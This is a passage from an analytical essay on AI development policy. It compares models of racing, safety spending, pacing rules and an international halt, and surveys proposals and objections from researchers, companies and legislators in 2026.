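The benefit of a pause depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a developer stops capability research for 12 months, keeps using 5% of its computing for safety, and then continues along the same path. In Gan's main scenario, a pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. By the same formulas, a pause halfway up the capability scale lowers it only to about 67%. By then the developer has already been exposed to a quarter of the total danger, and the existing systems have a hazard of about 5% a month, compared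 with 0.2% at the start.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives two reasons why a later pause might still be better. Research may be more productive when stronger systems are available to study, and its findings have less time to go out of date. But a later pause does not reduce the danger during the period before it.

### Three developers and a common rule

To examine how competition affects these figures, Gan models three developers that each choose what share of their computing to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Otherwise, one wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Under a common rule, all three instead put the same share into research, set to maximise their combined expected payoff.

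| Speed of development | Share of computing on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race, taking 18 months | 5% | 75% |
| All three race, taking about 16 months | 25% | 53.6% |
| One slows almost to a halt, the others race | 5% | 57% |
| A common rule that allows up to 12 months' delay | 5% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay, taking 69 months | 5% | about 6% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 25% | 4.1% |

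With no limit on delay, the common rule does far better than the requirement to spend 25%. Once the rule is in place, multiplying the safety share by five lowers the risk by less than two percentage points. But development takes more than four years longer under the rule than in a race. The rule leaves only 0.06% of computing for capability research, which is still enough to finish development because total computing grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months.

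A one-year delay helps much less, lowering the risk to 47%. By Gan's formulas, a 25% safety share would lower it to about 46% without any delay. On these assumptions, an extra year reduces the risk about as much as five times the safety budget does. Delay is much more effective than spending only if it lasts several years.

A developer that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule does. Its two rivals slow a little, cutting capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing. Most of the improvement comes from the assumption that each developer is responsible for a third of the danger, since removing one developer would by itself lower the risk from 75% to 60%.

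### Why developers race faster when they are safer

When every developer has to spend 25% on safety, the three developers in the model raise their capability research from 50% of computing to 75%. Each weighs the danger of going faster against the better chance of winning. Extra safety knowledge reduces that danger, so another month of delay prevents less harm, while the advantage of arriving a month earlier stays the same. The resulting speed-up raises the risk from about 46% to 53.6%, which cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit of the safety spending.

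Better safety research also gives developers a reason to speed up. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but developers would speed up until it was 66%. Rules that cover only safety effort, such as the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, leave this incentive in place.

Gan probably exaggerates the size of the response. When developers in the model put 25% of their computing into safety and 75% into capability research, they have none left for customers. They accept this because their payoff includes only what they expect to have at the end of the race. A real company would lose its income, and if it needed that income to pay for its chips, it would have less computing to move into capability research.

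The incentive to race comes mostly from the prize. In the main scenario, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers H by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. The rest comes from ordinary impatience, which raises the threshold more in a race because each developer considers only its own third of the damage.

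In the model, developers would also slow to the pace set by the common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about capabilities, because none could then get ahead. Real companies would withhold some findings, and publishing would help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### If the danger is smaller

Gan also considers a case in which the risk at full speed is 25%. The common rule then lowers it to 3.8%, so slowing down can reduce the risk by at most 21 percentage points instead of 69. The gap between what a developer wants and what the group wants is also smaller. A racing developer demands 6.9 times as much risk reduction for a month's delay as the common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the main scenario.

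Without any delay, the extra safety research that customers paid for in Gan's earlier calculation achieves about half of what the common rule does in this case, compared with about a third in the 75% case. In Gan's scenarios, the greater the danger, the larger the share of the possible improvement that requires slower development.

### A year of nothing but safety research

Spending and delay work best together. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a developer that puts all its computing into safety research for a year before starting on capability. By then its computing has quadrupled, so it can follow the original full-speed path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. It reaches each capability level exactly a year late. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in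 the main scenario.

That is nearly as low as under the common rule, with less than a quarter of the delay. But customers get nothing for the first two years, and lose 13% of the value they would have had from the service over five years. No company could easily survive this on its own, so it would need government money as well as an agreement with its rivals.

The result also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Suppose a government wants the hazard never to exceed about 1% a month and development to finish no more than a year late, which allows 30 months in total. Without safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the limit, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. This takes at least 17 months, even if all computing goes to safety research. If research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes at least 34 months, so no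 division of the computing can meet both limits.

### When rivals hold back without a rule

Developers might also slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, there is a risk of disaster, which may grow with the distance. Pausing does not remove the risk until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

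In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's. They compare racing, in which both firms always develop at top speed, with pacing, in which firms that are both at the threshold advance with it at speed g. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would lower the value of racing from the threshold by as much as the actual hazard does.

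| Effective hazard | What the firms may do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace |

The lower limit is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is below this limit, the firms would rather race even if they could trust each other. The upper limit is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing while its rival races. If the hazard is above this limit, the leader gains by slowing for a while whatever its rival does.

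Between the limits, both firms usually prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. Each will pace if it expects the other to, and will race otherwise. The firms could sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If the threshold rises faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.3, the firms race when g = 0.5 but pace when g = 0.9, because a firm that keeps to the faster-rising threshold gives up little growth. Faster progress in safety can therefore make restraint easier as well as reducing the danger directly. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research makes developers speed up. One reason for the difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid all danger by staying at the threshold, while Gan's developers face some at any speed.

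Restraint can also come too late. If the firms are already far above the threshold, waiting to reach it means a long period of danger with no growth, so they prefer to keep racing.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm releases a new system six months after building it, and its rival can't see the system until then. With g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of top-speed development before its rival can respond. In the middle region, firms then keep pacing only if the delay is short enough, at least when the hazard never rises above the upper limit. Outside evaluators who report on a firm's internal systems could shorten the delay, but they would make no difference in the lowest region, where firms race even when nothing is hidden.

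### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) leaves safety progress out of its model. Two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each chooses when to stop permanently. Only advancing the technology creates risk, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped, and they continue to profit from what they have built.

Waiting never makes the next step safer in this model, so only how far the firms go matters. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, they go no further than the point where one more step, taken while an equally advanced rival stays put, would raise a firm's profits by a proportion no greater than the hazard it adds. They go at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never started.

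In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for market share and the hazard grows by about half with each unit of technology. With the values they plot, a firm without a serious rival would stop after about 1.9 units, when the chance that a disaster has occurred is 44%. Two evenly matched firms can continue to about 3.5 units, when the chance is 78%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that a firm may choose a very high risk even without competition, because it counts only its own profits.

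If news that a rival has stopped takes too long to arrive, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can do harm, because it encourages each to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast news removes this problem.

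### How much of the advantage is an assumption

The high value of time in Gan's results is partly assumed. Gan took the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its guess that the risk would fall to 40% if outside assessors limited each company's risk. Gan then treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and chose σ to match, so the large benefit of a year's research comes from a judgment about regulation.

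The learning formula also gives more weight to time than to money. If all learning required safety computing and still grew with the square root of the safety share, a year at a 25% share would reduce later hazards to 10% instead of 19%, and would be worth 27 months at a 5% share instead of 19 months. If learning were proportional to the safety share, that year would be worth five years at 5%. Learning in the model depends only on the share of computing devoted to safety, not on the amount, so a developer that doubles its computing speeds up capability research but learns no more about safety.

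Soares's argument that some research must happen in order suggests that some limit on what money can do is realistic, but Gan did not estimate this limit from data. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* makes a stronger assumption, that the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever anyone spends. Their model can therefore show when firms will wait for safety to catch up, but not whether more money would have made the wait unnecessary.

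Some of Gan's other assumptions may make both time and money look more useful than they are. Gan assumes that everything people learn about weaker systems protects them equally well against stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares would reject. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the AI surpasses the best human experts, perhaps because it can then help align its successors. If it can't, the 6% under the common rule leaves out any danger after that point.

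The common rule keeps its advantage across the range of σ that Gan tested. If safety research is three-quarters as productive as assumed, the risk is 89% in a race and 7.4% under the rule. If it is twice as productive as assumed, the risk is 44% in a race and 3.5% under the rule.

### When delay does not help

In Gan's comparison, taking extra safety computing from capability research lowers the hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers, at the assumed productivity of safety research, because the resulting delay gives knowledge time to grow. If safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed, taking the computing from customers is better, because the delay then adds more danger than it removes.

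If σ is zero, slowing down only does harm. Suppose the risk at full speed is 75%, half of H comes from systems in use and half from new steps, and developers take twice as long over every level of capability. The half from systems in use doubles and the other half stays the same, so H rises from 1.39 to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 87.5%. Neither racing developers nor anyone setting a common rule for them would choose to slow down.

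This could happen if safety depends on an idea that nobody finds, or if researchers spend the extra time on the wrong problems. People could then avoid the danger only by stopping before they reached it. If all the danger comes from building more capable systems, as in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping at any point prevents any further danger. But if existing systems are dangerous too, the danger from those systems remains after a late stop. With Gan's figures, a developer that paused halfway up the capability scale, learned nothing more and kept using its systems would face a 47% chance of catastrophe within a year and 96% within five. If it had paused at the start, the chance over five years would be about 13%.

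## What kind of coordination each answer calls for

Governments and companies have to choose an agreement before they can be sure which kind they need. It could require every developer to spend enough on safety, limit how fast capabilities advance, or stop development before AGI.

### Making everyone spend enough

Companies normally have a reason to make their products safe, because customers, courts and regulators punish those that sell dangerous ones. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield explained why this may not work well for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, some of the harm falls on outsiders, and regulators know less about the technology than the companies do. Unless the companies cooperate, little then stops them from repeatedly cutting back on safety to compete with each other.

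In their analysis, a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals to do so, would lose little if they didn't, and would gain little by cheating. It also helps if everyone shares the benefits of cooperation and the damage when it fails. Most remedies for underspending on safety target one of these conditions. For example, audits give companies reason to trust each other, and penalties reduce what a company can gain by cheating.

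The accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 relies mostly on trust. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these sets a minimum for safety spending, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

California and New York already require developers to test their models and publish the results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes adding regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring audits by law. But an audit mainly shows whether a developer did what it was supposed to. Someone still has to decide how much safety is enough, and an auditor who finds a serious fault can't stop a training run without separate legal power.

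*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would leave that decision to government agencies. They would sort models into hazard levels, as the United States does with nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

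Six months may be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI's framework also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term. If Congress overrode state laws before a federal agency could do the work, developers might spend years under neither state nor federal rules.

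Liability could make a company take account of the harm it might do to outsiders. Amodei wants to keep ordinary civil liability, so that a company that followed every AI rule would still pay for damage its carelessness caused. But courts award damages after the harm is done, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay afterwards, which is impossible after an existential catastrophe. Liability can therefore prevent such a catastrophe only if the fear of paying for smaller accidents makes companies careful enough to avoid it.

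Companies also underspend on research that would help their rivals as much as themselves. They could fund it jointly or publish it. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a common standards body by early 2027.

Examiners can check fairly easily whether a company ran a required test. A minimum share of spending on safety is harder to check, because much research advances both safety and capability. On the earlier estimate, raising safety from 6% to a third of research computing would delay a developer by about two months, so one that secretly stayed at 6% would gain that much time on honest rivals.

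Even mild rules have opponents. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes a critic who saw a voluntary federal system as preparation for licensing AI models.

### Limiting the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, an American policy institute, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Because they asked for the means to slow down, even someone who expected safety spending to be enough could sign as a precaution.

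Christiano was fairly optimistic in 2019, but in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

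1. Every leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

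Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is the sufficiency view with more time added. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good execution and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

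In November, Amodei added five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they include making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and letting the authorities block the training or use of a model that falls short of the required safety standards. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait and has delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

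AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a nine-month wait. The wait would slow progress most if automated research was about to accelerate, and hardly at all if AI contributed little to AI research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose the wait.

Another option is to limit how companies use their computing power. They would use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Auditors would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of its code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be making discoveries that all its rivals could use. But companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which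 would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a 5% share for published safety research and raise it once the details worked.

### Pacing by risk

A limit on risk itself would stop companies only when it was unsafe to continue, and otherwise let them advance quickly. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that such arguments are common in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI has proposed that developers make one before they train a new frontier model, and is trying to do so itself. A safety case at that stage would come earlier than a pre-release review and also cover systems that a company only uses internally.

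Under the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. Gan's figures for the fall in risk, from 75% to about 40%, come from this proposal. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could achieve that reduction while staying ahead of China. With three leading companies, 40% works out to an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

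That figure fits a period of about 18 months, over which the three companies' risks combine to 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). If the rule stretched development to 30 months, the same monthly risk would combine to 60%. A monthly limit therefore has to be stricter the longer development takes. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's own blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows even in theory how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies could carry on as before with official approval. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. As a stopgap,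 he proposes keeping models less than six months old out of AI research, or capping the computing power used for it.

A computing limit is harder to abuse, because a government can't easily use it to punish one company and favour another. But most of the extra time it provides comes while AI systems are still fairly weak, before they are most dangerous and most useful for safety research.

Auditors inside the companies would check compliance by inspecting computing use and records of what AI agents had done, and by interviewing staff. A company that cheated could get months ahead while its rivals waited, which is more than it would gain by skimping on safety research.

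Coordination also faces legal obstacles. Companies that agree with each other to pause may break competition law, which *Coordinated Pausing* describes as one of the main difficulties. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order a slowdown with little preparation. A reader replied on the project's blog that the Defense Production Act, which the government might use, was meant to make factories produce more, and that writing a regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months, not counting any lawsuits from the companies.

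A national limit also lasts only as long as the country's lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Its *AI 2040* therefore recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries would make the research in their training data centres public, while data centres that only serve customers would stay private.

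### A halt

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty for the case in which no feasible safety spending would be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, only about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Developers could do runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. People could keep using existing AI systems considered safe.

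To enforce this, states would track AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be in a registered facility where inspectors could monitor its use. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Breaking the limit within months would require a much larger cluster, or many small ones secretly linked together.

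Better algorithms could make the limit useless by getting more capability from each operation, so the treaty also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The research ban is much harder to check because a few people can work on an algorithm almost anywhere, without the power and cooling a data centre needs. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

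Enforcement starts with measures such as trade restrictions. It can extend to sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centres, even in countries that never joined. A state that cheated successfully could take the lead while everyone else held back. But if the MIRI researchers are right about the danger, that state would be building a system that kills its own people too. States' temptation to cheat therefore depends a lot on whether their leaders believe this.

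The treaty has no end date. The halt is meant to last until AI development can proceed without risk of catastrophe, and deciding when that is would reopen disputes about how much evidence of safety is enough. Ending the halt could also be dangerous, because the chips that companies had been barred from using for capability research would still exist. The AI Futures Project warns that these chips could fuel a very fast race if an agreement collapsed, and its own plan addresses this by letting the parties destroy one another's computing power.

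The MIRI researchers think their treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but admit that the political will does not exist. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

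### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

President Trump opposes both binding rules and pacing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that they will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat's vote, a bill would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

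The public is less divided than these numbers suggest. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He expects narrower measures to have the best chance, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before training stronger ones.

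*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. Reuters reported that Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for reporting incidents is much less than a limit on development, but it could provide some of the contacts that a limit would need.

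### Objections to slowing down

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to benefit people alive now. He compares building it to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without better medicine. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Building it would then lengthen their lives on average even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

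This does not show that people should build AGI immediately, because building it may become safer with time. Bostrom's fuller models account for that, and for the better quality of life that people would miss while waiting. Under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

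About 0.7% of the people now alive die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay is therefore about as bad for them as an extra half a percentage point of risk. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 35 points, so the pause is well worth it even to people who care only about those now alive. If safety research is making no progress, a year's pause is wasted. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk.

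The usual political objection is competition from rivals abroad. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead to shape the rules for these systems, and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose the race, that racing might provoke a war, and that either side might lose control of what it builds. The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal them, so slower progress with better security might even leave the United States further ahead at the stage that matters.

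Other critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier. That would spare most start-ups, but not one trying to overtake Anthropic. A limit on the pace of development also tends to preserve the existing ranking of companies, regardless of intent.

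Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An authority able to stop any large training run would have enormous power, and the MIRI researchers themselves list the risk of authoritarianism among the drawbacks of their treaty. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving the power to certify and restrict dangerous systems to a body that works with the United Nations and has wider legitimacy than any one coalition. That would prevent a few countries from controlling the body, but it would slow decisions. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power, in whichever company or state won it.

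In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace disputes the most common objection to slowing down, which is that it can't be done. She points out that people have held back valuable technologies before, including human cloning, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Often this happened without a world treaty, mostly because of public dislike, professional norms, costs and bureaucracy. She also questions whether AI is an arms race. If the winner is likely to die with everyone else, racing can be a bad choice even for a country whose rival refuses to stop.

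Her examples have limits. Countries slowed nuclear power while building thousands of nuclear weapons, and dangerous AI may appeal to governments more as the weapons did than as nuclear power did. Those cases also didn't require perfect restraint, because one country growing modified crops does not endanger the rest. Still, the examples are good evidence against the idea that people always build whatever is profitable, and a partial slowdown might be all that safety research needs.

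### Which mistake costs more

If governments act on the sufficiency view and it is false, the catastrophe may happen even though every developer meets its spending target, and nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. In the earlier example, governments would be enforcing a 30-unit budget when the system needs 60.

Halting AGI development when safety spending would have been enough deprives people of years of medical and economic progress, and some die who could have lived. The halt can end when better evidence arrives, but a tyranny that grew out of enforcing it might not, and a rival that had cheated would keep its advantage.

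Suppose that going ahead carries a 50% risk of catastrophe if spending is not enough and none if it is, and that a ten-year halt costs 7% of the possible benefit to people now alive because that many of them die in the meantime. A halt is then better if the chance that spending is not enough is above these levels:

| What the halt does | Chance above which it is better |
|---|---|
| Removes the whole risk | 14% |
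| Halves the risk | 26% |
| Removes the whole risk, but has a 10% chance of causing permanent tyranny | 33% |

The last row treats permanent tyranny as no better or worse than the catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that spending is enough would favour a halt in the first two cases but not in the third. If the harm from delay counted for nothing, for instance because future generations mattered far more than a few years, the first two levels would fall to zero but the third only to 20%. People who disagree about a halt may therefore disagree mainly about how governments would use the power to enforce it.

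The calculation compares only two courses of action. Governments could instead begin with spending rules and move to limits on pace or a halt if the evidence worsened. That would avoid much of the loss from an unnecessary halt, provided the warning came early enough and the means of slowing down were ready.

### Steps that help in either case

Tools for checking how others use their computers take time to develop and would be useful under either view. An auditor who can confirm how a company divides its computing can enforce a minimum for safety research, a maximum for capability research, or a ban. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government try a safety minimum of 5% to 20% now, partly to learn how such checks work in practice.

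Embedded auditors may be enough within one country. An agreement between states has to work even though governments control their own data centres and can tamper with the hardware, so the AI Futures Project also wants devices that monitor the traffic between chips. States would need to prevent large stockpiles of unregistered chips, because inspectors can't monitor a data centre they don't know about. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare such measures and to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

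Companies could also tell outsiders more about their unreleased models, including how capable the models are, how much of the company's research they do, and what has gone wrong. A regulator who expects feasible safety spending to be enough can use this information to set standards, and one who doesn't can use it to decide when to stop development. Rivals would also notice sooner if someone broke an agreement. Companies have a commercial reason to keep this information secret, so the government may have to require them to disclose it.

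Better protection against model theft would also help. Theft weakens any limit on the pace of development, and a company that expects its models to be stolen has less reason to slow down.

Technical safety research is useful even if AI development needs to halt, because the halt can end safely only if someone learns how to build safe systems. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supports significant effort on restraint but disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to work on almost nothing else.
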